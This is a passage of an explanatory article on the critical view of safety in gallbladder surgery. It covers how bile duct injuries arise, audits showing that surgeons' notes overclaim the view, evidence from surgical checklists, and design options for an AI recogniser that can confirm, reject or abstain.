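# Should a surgical AI refuse to confirm a safety checkpoint it cannot verify?

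## What does the surgeon check before cutting, and what could an AI confirm?

In laparoscopic cholecystectomy, a surgeon removes the gallbladder through a few small cuts in the abdomen while watching a camera image on a screen. Partway through, the surgeon closes two small tubes with clips and cuts them. If one is the wrong tube, the patient may face major reconstructive surgery and years of follow-up. Surgeons therefore have a visual check to make before cutting, called the critical view of safety (CVS). Researchers have built AI models that judge from the operative video whether the surgeon has achieved this view. Sometimes a model will be unable to verify it when the surgeon wants confirmation. What the model should do then depends on what the check is for and why surgeons make mistakes without it.

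### The operation and the cut

The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. Bile leaves the liver through a main duct, which is called the common hepatic duct until the gallbladder's short cystic duct joins it from the side, and the common bile duct from there to the bowel. A small vessel, the cystic artery, supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut through the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the other ducts and vessels intact. People manage well without a gallbladder because bile can flow straight from the liver to the bowel, but they need the main duct to carry it.

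The ducts lie close together, and fat, scar or inflamed tissue often hides where they meet. The surgeon pulls on the gallbladder to stretch this tissue, clears it away in small pieces, clips what looks like the cystic duct, and makes a cut that cannot be undone. In the most common major injury, the surgeon also removes a length of the main duct along with the gallbladder, leaving a gap. Repair then often involves sewing the remaining duct to the bowel.

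*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reports major injuries in about 0.15–0.36% of operations in recent large series, and rates of 0.4–1.5% on broader definitions that include lesser injuries and bile leaks. *A perspective on the critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Strasberg, 2017) reports that major injuries rose from about 1 per 1,000 operations to about 3 when keyhole surgery began to replace the older open operation. American surgeons remove between 750,000 and a million gallbladders a year, and *Safe cholecystectomy multi society practice guideline* (Brunt, Deziel and colleagues) calculates that a rate of 0.3% means 2,300 to 3,000 injured patients annually.

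A 2025 guideline on repair from SAGES, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, and a sister society cites death rates of 3 to 20% for these injuries, depending on timing, available expertise and which patients a study includes. About one patient in ten later develops a stricture, a scarred narrowing of the duct that often needs further treatment, and the guideline panel advises at least ten years of follow-up after surgical repair. Surgeons discover only 15–30% of the injuries during the operation. The rest come to light afterwards, when bile has leaked into the abdomen or backed up behind a clip.

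### Why a surgeon can be certain and wrong

Many bile duct injuries go unnoticed during the operation, which is a clue to how they happen. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) examined 252 major injuries in patients referred by other surgeons. They had the operative notes and X-rays, as well as unedited video of 22 of the operations. For each injury, they asked whether the surgeon had misperceived the anatomy, made a poor decision or handled the instruments badly. They named a visual illusion as the primary cause in 97% of cases and faulty technique in 3%. Gaps in knowledge or judgment contributed to some injuries, but Way and colleagues did not find them to be the primary cause.

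In 61% of the injuries, the surgeon deliberately cut all the way through the common bile duct, believing it was the cystic duct. The videos show how this mistake develops. Tissue holds the neck of the gallbladder against the main duct and hides the cystic duct behind it. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the main duct stands out and seems to run straight into it, as a cystic duct would. Careful dissection then reinforces the mistake, because as the surgeon strips tissue from the main duct, the duct begins to move with the gallbladder and increasingly resembles the cystic duct. Way and colleagues judged the surgeons on these tapes to be adequately skilled, since they lost little blood and dissected cleanly, even though they were dissecting in the wrong place.

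The surgeon's certainty comes from how human vision works. The brain unconsciously guesses at shapes from partial evidence and leans towards familiar ones. Way and colleagues illustrate this with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three black discs with wedges missing, in which most people see a bright white triangle that nobody has drawn. They still see it when they know it is an illusion. A surgeon looking for a cystic duct among half-covered tissue matches fragments to a remembered pattern in the same way, and seems simply to see the duct, with no sense of having guessed. Keyhole surgery makes a wrong guess harder to correct, because the surgeon cannot feel the tissue by hand and a flat picture from a fixed position gives less sense of depth.

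Once surgeons have settled on an answer, they interpret later evidence to fit it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In 75% of the operations the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. In 33 cases the surgeon switched to an open operation because the view was poor, and even then found the injury in only six. When surgeons came across an unexpected extra duct, which was often the other end of the one they had cut, they usually took it for a harmless variant called an "accessory" duct. The most telling evidence comes from cholangiography, in which surgeons inject dye into the ducts during the operation and X-ray them. In this series 43 of 60 routine images showed the injury, and the surgeons read nine of them correctly. The series includes only patients who were injured, so it leaves out every operation in which an X-ray prevented the mistake, but it shows that surgeons can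 overlook contrary evidence even when it is on a screen.

The 97% figure also depends on how Way and colleagues classified injuries. They counted an injury as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut a duct believing it was another, or damaged an unseen duct while working at what seemed a safe distance. They counted it as poor technique only if the dissection was clumsy or the surgeon accidentally cut or burned a duct already identified. These definitions will put most injuries under misperception. The figure is good evidence that surgeons nearly always did what they meant to do, but were mistaken about the anatomy. The claim that a perceptual illusion caused the mistake is an interpretation. It rests most heavily on 22 tapes, with no matching set of operations in which surgeons met the same appearance and were not misled by it.

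Strasberg reached a similar view after he and his co-workers collected surgeons' notes from operations that ended in injury. They found that the surgeons had been relying on the "infundibular" technique, in which the surgeon identifies the cystic duct by the funnel shape where it meets the gallbladder. In a badly inflamed abdomen, the main duct can have the same funnel shape. Strasberg adds that when a method fails only once in 300 operations, the 299 successes build the surgeon's confidence in it.

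### The three conditions

A surgeon who feels sure therefore needs a test that does not depend on feeling sure. The CVS is meant to supply one. Strasberg described the idea with colleagues in 1992, and the name followed in 1995. It consists of three conditions, all of which have to hold before the surgeon clips or cuts anything:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue out of the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver.
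- The surgeon has freed the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the cystic plate, the fibrous bed on which the gallbladder sits, is in view.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The reasoning comes from open surgery, where the surgeon would identify the likely duct and artery, then detach the whole gallbladder from the liver until it hung by those two structures alone. If nothing else holds it, they must be the right ones. In keyhole surgery, a fully detached gallbladder twists and makes clipping awkward. Strasberg and Brunt (2010), in *Rationale and Use of the Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, explain that freeing only the lower part gives the same assurance, provided the surgeon frees enough of it. With mild inflammation, exposing about a centimetre of the plate may be enough. If the gallbladder is scarred, the surgeon has to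 go further, because scar tissue in the triangle can have the same dull white colour as the plate. Strasberg and Brunt's test is whether the only step left after dividing the two structures would plainly be to lift the rest of the gallbladder off the liver. They also warn against a common shortcut, in which the surgeon opens a gap on either side of the artery and mistakes these two "windows" for the critical view.

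A surgeon using the CVS can still start out on the wrong duct. But a surgeon who has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct will struggle to clear the triangle, expose the plate and end up with two structures. SAGES counts this warning among the method's chief benefits. The surgeon can then call a colleague, take an X-ray or turn to a bail-out, a safer alternative such as removing only part of the gallbladder. The CVS offers no protection if the surgeon presses on and tears a duct while trying to achieve the view.

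Strasberg and Brunt treat finding the critical view of safety and affirming it as separate steps. The surgeon finds the view gradually by dissecting, then stops to affirm it. During this pause, they want the surgeon to show the view from the front and from behind and ideally get the assistant's agreement, as a pilot and copilot agree on critical points of identification in flight.

The evidence that the CVS prevents injuries is suggestive but weak. Strasberg and Brunt cite a series of 3,042 patients in which misidentification caused no injuries, though the usual rates would predict several. Brunt and colleagues pooled four such series and got a rate of 2 injuries per million operations with the CVS, compared with 1,500 per million with the infundibular technique. But the four series included only 5,446 operations, far too few to establish a rate that low, and the guideline group judged the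 comparison to be at high risk of bias. A proper trial would need about 4,500 patients in each arm, and nobody has run one.

### What the guidelines ask for

Guideline writers have nonetheless settled on the CVS. Brunt and colleagues, writing for five surgical societies, suggest that surgeons use it, and label the suggestion expert opinion. They strongly recommend imaging the ducts when the anatomy is uncertain. They could not agree on whether surgeons should photograph or film the view, partly because of worries about lawsuits. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries* sets out the three conditions and proposes a "momentary pause" to confirm the CVS from front and back before the surgeon clips or cuts any duct. The final decision stays with the operating surgeon. A 2026 review by Visconti-Lopez and co-authors likewise lists a formal pause among its main preventive steps, but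 notes that several such recommendations rest on expert consensus.

Whether to image the ducts is less settled. *New Guideline on Cholangiography During Cholecystectomy Is Released by SAGES* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the newest SAGES guidance favours a routine X-ray of the ducts in every patient, with room for individual judgment when blood tests are normal, the critical view is clear and there is no other reason for an image. Three months later, Mullens and colleagues published a study of 434,696 older Americans on Medicare. According to the American College of Surgeons' *Intraoperative Cholangiography Use Variation Does Not Affect Bile Duct Injury Rates* (2026), patients had injuries needing surgical repair at similar rates whether their surgeons always, sometimes or never took the X-ray. The study covered only inpatients, with an average age near 75, and it compared surgeons' habits,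 so it does not rule out a benefit when the anatomy is unclear. If surgeons follow the SAGES guidance, a judgment that the critical view is clear helps determine whether to skip the X-ray as well as whether to cut.

### Three answers, and three things an AI could withhold

The pause is the natural place for an AI to contribute. A recogniser is an AI model that uses the operative video to score whether each CVS condition holds. It could return one of three answers.

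"Met" confirms only that the video shows all three conditions at that moment. It does not mean that the next cut is safe. It also does not show where the main duct runs, since the CVS does not require the surgeon to expose that duct.

"Not met" means the AI has evidence against at least one condition, such as fat still in the triangle or a third structure running into the gallbladder.

"Cannot tell" means the video does not show whether the checkpoint has been met. Smoke or blood may cover the field, or the surgeon may have shown only the front of the triangle.

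If any of the three conditions fails, the answer is "not met", however good the other two look. If none has failed but the AI cannot judge one of them, the answer is "cannot tell". Both answers withhold confirmation, but only "cannot tell" counts as abstention. The difference matters to the surgeon because "not met" points to more dissection or a change of plan, whereas "cannot tell" may only require wiping the lens and turning the gallbladder over.

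The AI can also withhold different things. In the mildest case, it withholds only a spoken or on-screen confirmation, and the surgeon remains free to clip and cut. An AI output that informs the surgeon without blocking any action is an advisory check.

An AI could also refuse to help with the operative note, into which Strasberg recommends that surgeons dictate each of the three conditions. Instead of drafting that passage and attaching the images, it would leave the surgeon to write the note unaided. The operation would go ahead either way, but the refusal would change the account available later to another surgeon, a hospital reviewer or a court.

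Or the AI could impose a hard stop, so that the clip applier or cutting device will not work until the AI confirms the view or someone overrides it. This requires a device controlled by software, so it would not work with an ordinary hand-squeezed clip applier.

Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no study in which an AI of this kind had reduced bile duct injury or improved any other patient outcome. Designers also choose separately what the system says when it cannot verify a checkpoint and what, if anything, it withholds. One system might announce "cannot tell", record that answer and leave the clip applier working, while another might say nothing and leave a line of the operative note blank.

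## How often is the critical view declared when it is not there?

When a hospital keeps both the surgeon's operative note and the video, reviewers can check the video for the critical view that the surgeon claimed. Researchers in the Netherlands and Israel did this, and in both hospitals surgeons claimed the view more often than reviewers could find it.

### What surgeons wrote and what reviewers saw

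*Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Nijssen, Schreinemakers and colleagues, 2015) examined operations that were followed by complications. Of 1,108 consecutive patients at a Dutch teaching hospital between 2009 and 2011, 98 had a complication within 30 days, ranging from wound infection to bile duct injury. Usable video existed for 65 of them. A surgical intern, a senior resident and a specialist surgeon judged the three conditions on each video without knowing the patient's outcome. The CVS was recorded as achieved in the notes for 52 of the 65 operations (80%), but the reviewers found it in only seven (10.8%). In at least 45 operations, therefore, the notes recorded a view that the reviewers could not see.

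For comparison, the same reviewers watched 75 planned operations that had led to no complications. The surgeons claimed the CVS in their notes for 73 of these (97%), and the reviewers found it in 54 (72%). None of the study's 11 videos from patients with bile duct injuries showed the CVS, although the surgeons had claimed it in eight. The reviewers agreed on almost every video, but they knew the purpose of the study. They also required a view all the way round the cystic duct, which is stricter than the three conditions Strasberg and Brunt describe.

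*AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared surgeons' written reports and the output of a commercial AI platform from Theator with expert review of the surgical videos. It covered 279 consecutive videos recorded at Tel Aviv Medical Center between December 2022 and August 2023. Three expert surgeons watched every video twice, and their majority verdict served as the reference. The experts found the CVS in 74.2% of operations, while the written reports claimed it in 92.5% and the AI confirmed it in 55.2%.

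| | Experts found the CVS (207 operations) | Experts did not (72 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Written report claimed it | 199 | 59 |
| Written report denied it | 2 | 7 |
| Written report did not mention it | 6 | 6 |
| AI confirmed it | 144 | 10 |
| AI withheld confirmation | 63 | 62 |

The reports and the AI each matched the experts in 73.8% of operations, but they tended to make opposite errors. Surgeons claimed the view in 59 of the 72 operations where a majority of the expert panel rejected it, while the AI confirmed it in only 10 of them. But the AI also withheld confirmation in 63 operations that the experts accepted, so half of its refusals were wrong by the experts' standard. The platform could only answer yes or no on each condition, so some refusals may reflect unclear video rather than incomplete dissection.

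The Tel Aviv surgeons overclaimed even though their departments were watching the CVS closely. *Surgical Intelligence Can Lead to Higher Adoption of Best Practices* (Fried, Ortenzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same series of 279 operations by 46 surgeons. From March 2023 the department heads ran a campaign to reach the CVS in 75% of operations, and surgeons could look up the platform's assessment of their own cases. The rate measured by the platform rose from 39.2% in the first three months to 69.2% in the last three.

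Fried and colleagues report that the platform was over 95% accurate on these videos, measured against two surgeons' annotations. That is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% agreement with a panel of three that Dayan and colleagues found. Several of Fried's co-authors work for Theator, and Fried and Ortenzi advise the company.

### The conditions surgeons most often miss

Other audits had no operative notes to compare with the videos, but they show which part of the view is usually missing. Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, reviewed 106 videos from 11 surgical teams in Veracruz, Mexico. Expert surgeons gave each of the view's three conditions up to two points, and 54.7% of operations scored the five or six points counted as satisfactory. Two structures were clearly visible in 81.1% of operations, but the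 hepatocystic triangle was clearly exposed in only 55.7% and the cystic plate in 53.8%.

The pattern was similar in Sichuan, China, where Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, used an AI system to score 169 videos and had three experts correct the results. Surgeons had entered the videos in a competition, so they presumably thought them good. After excluding nine operations in which the surgeon had gone straight to a bail-out, 24 of the remaining 160 (15%) reached five points. More than half fully met the two-structure condition, but fewer than three in ten fully met either of the other two conditions.

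The Tel Aviv platform produced the opposite result. In the months before the campaign, it recorded the two-structure condition as met in only 42.2% of operations, compared with more than 80% for each of the other two conditions. But its scores for this condition matched the experts' in only 70.9% of cases, against about 90% for the others. Dayan and colleagues suggest that its timing rule was too strict, because it tended to mark the view as missed if the surgeon dissected even slightly after dividing the first structure. The audits in Mexico and China are better evidence on this point because experts did the scoring or corrected it. They suggest that surgeons usually display two structures and leave the triangle or the plate unfinished, which is a serious gap because uncleared tissue can hide a third structure.

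The evidence is thinner for robotic surgery. In *Online videos of robotic-assisted cholecystectomies*, Brian, Gomes and colleagues (2024) scored 50 widely watched videos from YouTube and a surgeons' Facebook group, and only four (8%) passed. Surgeons select and edit such videos, and the reviewers lacked the operating surgeon's three-dimensional view, so 8% is a poor estimate of the rate in practice. It does show what surgeons who learn from these videos are copying. *White paper* (Porter, Jorge and colleagues, 2026), a SAGES paper on robotic gallbladder removal, also describes "variable adherence" to the CVS. In an earlier draft, Porter and colleagues noted that the problem extends to keyhole surgery without a robot, and that surgeons' self-assessments are not enough to ensure that they follow the method.

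### Why surgeons claim a view they do not have

Nijssen and colleagues could not tell whether surgeons believed they had reached the CVS or wrote so out of routine. Some of the surgeons who injured a duct probably believed it, since Way and colleagues showed how convincing the wrong anatomy can look. But mistaking one duct for another cannot explain most of the false notes. In the Dutch comparison group, at least 19 notes claimed a view that the reviewers could not find, and none of those patients had a bile duct injury. No patient in the Tel Aviv series had one either. These surgeons had almost certainly identified the right duct, but they either wrongly believed they had finished the dissection or did not check.

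Many surgeons also have only a loose idea of what the CVS requires. When Jin and colleagues surveyed 105 of the competition's entrants, 81% recognised the basic concept, but only five correctly identified all three conditions. Asked what they routinely considered during surgery, 77% chose the two structures, 35% the cleared triangle and 26% the exposed plate. The videos show nearly the same imbalance. Jin and colleagues also cite a Dutch survey in which 98.2% of surgeons said they used the CVS, but only 16.9% could identify its three conditions. A surgeon who thinks that seeing the two structures is enough can write "CVS achieved" in good faith. When Fried presented the Tel Aviv results at a surgical meeting, the surgeon Carla Pugh suggested that the campaign may have worked by getting the department to agree on what the view was.

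Routine is another likely cause. Dutch guidelines call for the note to state whether the surgeon reached the CVS, and that statement can easily become a stock phrase. Dayan and colleagues point to templates that assume the view was fully achieved, notes written afterwards from memory, and worries about lawsuits. Only nine of the 279 Tel Aviv reports stated that the surgeon had not achieved the view. In the Dutch study, however, surgeons claimed the CVS in 80% of the operations that led to complications and 97% of the uncomplicated ones, so some of them were adjusting the note to the case.

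Inflammation can explain why the view is missing, but not why a surgeon would claim to have achieved it. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* that difficult anatomy or disease sometimes makes the CVS impossible to achieve. In Veracruz the scores fell as inflammation worsened, and Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues warn that insisting on the view in such cases may raise the risk of injury. But surgeons often fail to achieve it in easy operations too. In Sichuan only 18% of operations without marked inflammation passed, compared with 10% of those with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Brian and colleagues found no link between inflammation and score in the robotic videos.

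If the surgeon cannot achieve the view, an accurate entry records that and what the surgeon did instead. Fried told the same meeting that none of the Tel Aviv operations had ended in partial removal of the gallbladder, a bail-out procedure. That includes the 72 operations in which the experts found no CVS.

*Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* (Addasi, Al-Sabe’ and colleagues, 2025) relied on operative notes, without video, from a hospital in Jordan. The notes recorded the critical view in 69.6% of operations by consultants and 60.0% by residents. Contrary to expectation, they recorded it more often when the gallbladder was acutely inflamed, possibly because surgeons document emergency operations differently. Together, the studies are more consistent with loose definitions and routine wording than with widespread confusion about the anatomy.

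### Does the critical view prevent injuries?

The Dutch results are weaker evidence that the critical view of safety (CVS) prevents bile duct injuries than they first appear. Reviewers found the CVS in none of the 11 operations that injured a bile duct and in 72% of those without complications. But they also found it in only seven of the 54 operations that led to other complications. The most common of these other complications across the hospital's patients were unexplained abdominal pain and wound infection. Identifying the right duct cannot prevent a wound infection, so something else must link the missing view to these complications, perhaps difficult disease or less careful dissection. The same factor could also explain some of the bile duct injuries.

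Many of those injuries also did not involve a misidentified duct, which is the error the CVS is meant to catch. Of the 19 injuries in the hospital's whole series, 13 were minor leaks into the gallbladder bed and six were major, so at least five of the 11 videos must show a minor leak.

False claims distort any study that relies on the surgeon's word. Using only the notes, Nijssen and colleagues would have recorded eight injuries that happened despite the CVS, but from the video they recorded none. El Sayed, Abd El Naser and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Structured Education on Young Surgeons’ Ability*, refer to a "CVS Paradox", in which some centres report using the method but see no fall in injuries. Overclaiming could produce this paradox even if a real critical view protects patients well, but the same pattern would appear if the view did not protect them at all.

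The recent audits are too small to settle the matter. Neither the Tel Aviv nor the Veracruz series included a bile duct injury, but at a rate of 0.3%, only about one would be expected in their 385 operations. Fried and colleagues found that operations with the CVS were 13 minutes shorter on average and less likely to involve an unwanted event (62% against 76%). Most of these events were minor, such as spilled bile or gallstones. Easier operations could also be both quicker and more likely to reach the view. Fried and colleagues found no sign that disease severity explained the difference, but they could not properly account for individual surgeons' skill.

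Overclaiming would make a randomised trial even harder to run, because injuries are so rare that the trial would already need an estimated 4,500 patients in each arm. If surgeons told to use the CVS achieved it only half the time, the difference between the arms would shrink by about half, and the trial would need roughly four times as many patients to detect it. Researchers would have to check the videos to know in which operations the CVS was achieved. Surgeons might also hesitate to assign patients to an arm that omits a step their guidelines recommend.

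The case for the CVS therefore still rests mainly on its logic. It is a sensible precaution whose benefit nobody has measured well.

### What an independent check would add

A surgeon's written claim is very weak evidence that the critical view was there. In Tel Aviv, surgeons claimed it in 96% of the operations where the experts accepted the view and in 82% of those where they rejected it. The overall rate alone puts the chance of a true critical view in a given operation at 74%. The surgeon's claim raises that to 77%, while confirmation by the AI raises it to 93.5%.

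This is a good argument for having someone or something other than the operating surgeon look. It applies to a colleague as much as to an AI, if the colleague knows all three conditions. An independent check would be most useful for the triangle and the plate, which surgeons tend to overlook. It could also correct a loose definition during the operation, while there is still time to dissect further or choose a bail-out.

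The evidence comes from notes and recordings, though, not from asking surgeons during operations. A surgeon who writes a stock phrase an hour later might answer more carefully if asked just before applying the clips. The Tel Aviv comparison likewise tested the AI as a way of documenting operations, but did not test whether its verdict would change what a surgeon did next.

Injuries are also so rare that most refusals would come in operations that would have ended well anyway. In 1,000 operations like those in Tel Aviv, the experts would find the CVS missing in about 258, and at the usual rate about three patients would have a major bile duct injury. Even if all three were among the 258, a perfectly accurate check would withhold confirmation in 255 operations without such an injury. The Tel Aviv platform would withhold it about 448 times. Surgeons who ignored every refusal would almost never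 see an injury follow, so experience would give them little reason to heed the next one.

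## What do surgical checklists show about saying yes without checking?

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a safety checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud in every operation, though it rarely seems to matter in any given one. By 2014, almost 6,000 hospitals were using it or had expressed interest. Researchers have since studied whether patients did better with the checklist and how often teams actually went through the items.

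### The three pauses

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes each of the checklist's 19 items, which are spread over three pauses.

- **Sign in**, before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation and their consent. They check the mark on the surgical site and the device that measures blood oxygen, and go over allergies, the airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.
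- **Time out**, before the first incision. The whole team takes part. They introduce themselves, confirm the patient, site and procedure again, and check that antibiotics went in within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. The surgeon describes the critical steps and anything unexpected that might come up.
- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse goes through the name of the procedure, the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, and the label on any specimen. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

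Most of these items concern facts that someone other than the surgeon can look up or count, but the CVS is a judgment about the surgeon's own dissection. It also comes up during the operation, between the time out and the sign out, so the WHO checklist has no item for it.

### Eight hospitals and a province

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded the outcomes of 3,733 operations, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded those of 3,955 more. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

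They also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and confirming the patient's identity aloud. Teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterwards. Even in a closely watched study, teams missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

The results from individual hospitals make it hard to say why patients did better. At one hospital in a rich country, teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something other than those steps must explain the drop. The cause may have been better communication, since the checklist also requires introductions and briefings, or something largely unrelated to the checklist. At a hospital in a poorer country, one item, giving antibiotics properly, probably explains much of the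 improvement. The share of patients who got them properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

Every hospital in the study had a local leader, a trained data collector and feedback on its weak spots. Ontario's hospitals introduced surgical checklists without most of that support. From July 2010, the province's health ministry required them to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used administrative health records to compare three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after. The comparison covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 procedures.

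After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and either difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a modest benefit but excludes a drop of nearly half, such as Haynes and colleagues saw.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with because about 60% were having day surgery. That doesn't account for the result, since deaths did not fall significantly among inpatients or emergency cases either. Administrative records also miss some complications, as Urbach and colleagues acknowledge, but they are unlikely to miss deaths.

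Some of the people who had promoted the checklist, including a surgeon who had travelled across Canada to help hospitals adopt it, objected strongly in a response published by Longwoods. They criticised the study's methods and warned that publishing it might harm patients. Urbach and colleagues offered two explanations for their results. One was that Ontario's teams had not really followed the checklist. The other was that earlier studies had overstated its effect, because staff who know they are being studied tend to perform better and because hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.

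Urbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Borchard and colleagues in which deaths were 43% lower and complications 37% lower with a checklist. But it combined three before-and-after studies that, like the WHO study, had no comparison group over the same period, so pooling them could not show whether the checklist caused the difference. Later research has mostly favoured checklists. However, when researchers repeated the Ontario comparison for children, complications followed 4.08% of operations before the checklist was introduced and 4.12% after.

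The evidence suggests that a checklist can help when a hospital works at using it, but that simply requiring one achieves little. The effect of a requirement depends on what teams were actually doing when they reported using the checklist.

### What "completed" means

From mid-2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations. In early 2013, nearly all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, was sceptical of these figures in an editorial published alongside the study. The Hospitalist based the headline of its 2014 article, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, on his doubt.

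The reported figure was the share of operations in which the team used a checklist. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the checklist counted as complete. A single yes therefore covered every item on the list, much as "CVS achieved" in an operative note covers three conditions and often overstates how fully they were met.

Researchers who looked at the items separately got much lower figures. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found that teams at a children's hospital went through only four of 13 items in most cases. Urbach and colleagues cite a study by van Klei and co-authors of a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, but teams fully completed it in 39% of operations.

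In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 77% lower than before for patients whose teams completed it, and no lower for other patients. A checklist is unlikely to prevent three deaths in four, so this result is weaker evidence for doing the check properly than it looks. Teams probably skip items when a patient is bleeding or deteriorating, and those patients are more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection explains much of the poor outcome among patients whose teams didn't finish the list.

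*Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist*, an account of a British pilot, describes how checks became less thorough as teams grew familiar with the list. Teams went faster and cut items to single words, such as "antibiotics". One team knew the list well enough to run it from memory, and sometimes left items out. Some teams used it to pass on important information, while others treated it as a "tick box" exercise. Teams had the most trouble with the sign out, largely because it was unclear when in the operation it should happen.

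A quick "yes" to a one-word prompt is not necessarily a failure, since the anaesthetist may remember giving the drug five minutes earlier. But an automatic "yes" sounds the same, so nobody else in the room can tell which it was, and neither can anyone who reads the form later.

Hospitals can reverse the decline. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes work on the problem at a children's hospital. Staff there had originally expected the surgeon to run the checklist, but nobody had specified what the surgeon should do. The hospital had staff adapt the list to their own work, clarified what each item meant and standardised how teams went through the list. Adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations over two years, according to ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation.

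It may also help to have someone present who knows the answer and cares about it. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* covers 484 checks that staff made in 2016 and 2017 before anaesthetising a child. Observers counted an item only if someone said it aloud, and by that standard teams completed 41% of the lists. They did better when a parent was paying attention and understood the questions. A parent knows the child's name, weight and allergies, and would notice a mistake. But careful staff may also be better at engaging parents, so the parents may explain only part of the difference.

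### Five seconds before the clip

In gallbladder surgery, the closest equivalent to a checklist item is the pause that surgical societies recommend before clipping. Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*, tested one at a university hospital in Strasbourg. In a short talk at a morning staff meeting in December 2018, two of them asked surgeons to stop for five seconds before clipping or dividing the cystic duct or artery, point out the three CVS conditions to their assistant, and say them aloud. The surgeons got no further training on the CVS during the study.

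Two reviewers then watched videos of 343 operations by 17 surgeons, from the year before the talk and the year after, and a more experienced surgeon settled their disagreements. The share of operations that achieved the CVS rose from 15.9% to 44.1%, excluding those in which the surgeon turned to a bail-out. Exposure of the cystic plate, the condition that surgeons often neglect, improved most, from 26.8% to 64.1%. Senior residents improved from 7% to 39%, and consultants from 29% to 51%.

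Bail-outs became more common too, so counting every operation gives a fuller picture of what the surgeons did:

| | Year before (171 operations) | Year after (172 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the CVS | 25 (15%) | 64 (37%) |
| Turned to a bail-out | 14 (8%) | 27 (16%) |
| Did neither | 132 (77%) | 81 (47%) |

This is a large change for one short talk. Part of it must have happened before the pause, because the typical time from the start of the operation to the first clip rose from about 17 minutes to 23. Surgeons who know they will have to describe three conditions aloud have a reason to dissect until they can. Harder cases may also have added time, since more of the patients in the second year had previously had an acutely inflamed gallbladder (52% against 39%). Those cases should have made the view harder to achieve, so they do not explain the improvement.

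The study has weaknesses that make the size of the effect uncertain. It had no comparison group, and one of the two main video reviewers had also given the talk. Surgeons knew that the department recorded operations, although it did so in both years. No patient in either year had a major bile duct injury, and the study was far too small to show a difference in injuries. Most of the extra bail-outs were "fundus-first" operations, in which the surgeon starts at the far end of the gallbladder and works towards the ducts. Surgeons disagree about whether that is the best alternative.

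The effect also faded, as surgeons achieved the CVS in almost 70% of operations soon after the talk, but the rate had settled at about 45% a year later. Mascagni and colleagues take the early peak as a sign that the surgeons knew how to achieve the CVS, and suspect that they gradually stopped pausing. They could not confirm this because nobody in the operating room recorded whether the surgeons paused.

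That gap matters for anyone designing an AI check. In 81 operations in the second year, the surgeon went ahead with neither the view nor a bail-out. Some of these surgeons may have forgotten to pause. A reminder at the right moment would help them, and software could give one every time without lapsing after a few months. Others may have paused, looked at an incomplete dissection and declared it complete. A reminder would not help these surgeons, who would need someone else to look and disagree.

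### Would anyone in the room object?

The assistant is the obvious person to disagree, since they are watching the same screen, but they are often junior to the surgeon and may depend on the surgeon for teaching and references.

*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial with 55 medical students. The researchers taught the students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated removal of a fallopian tube. With half of the students, the surgeon followed an encouraging script, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." He told the others to do as he said and save their questions for next time. Later in the operation, he told every student to cut without burning first.

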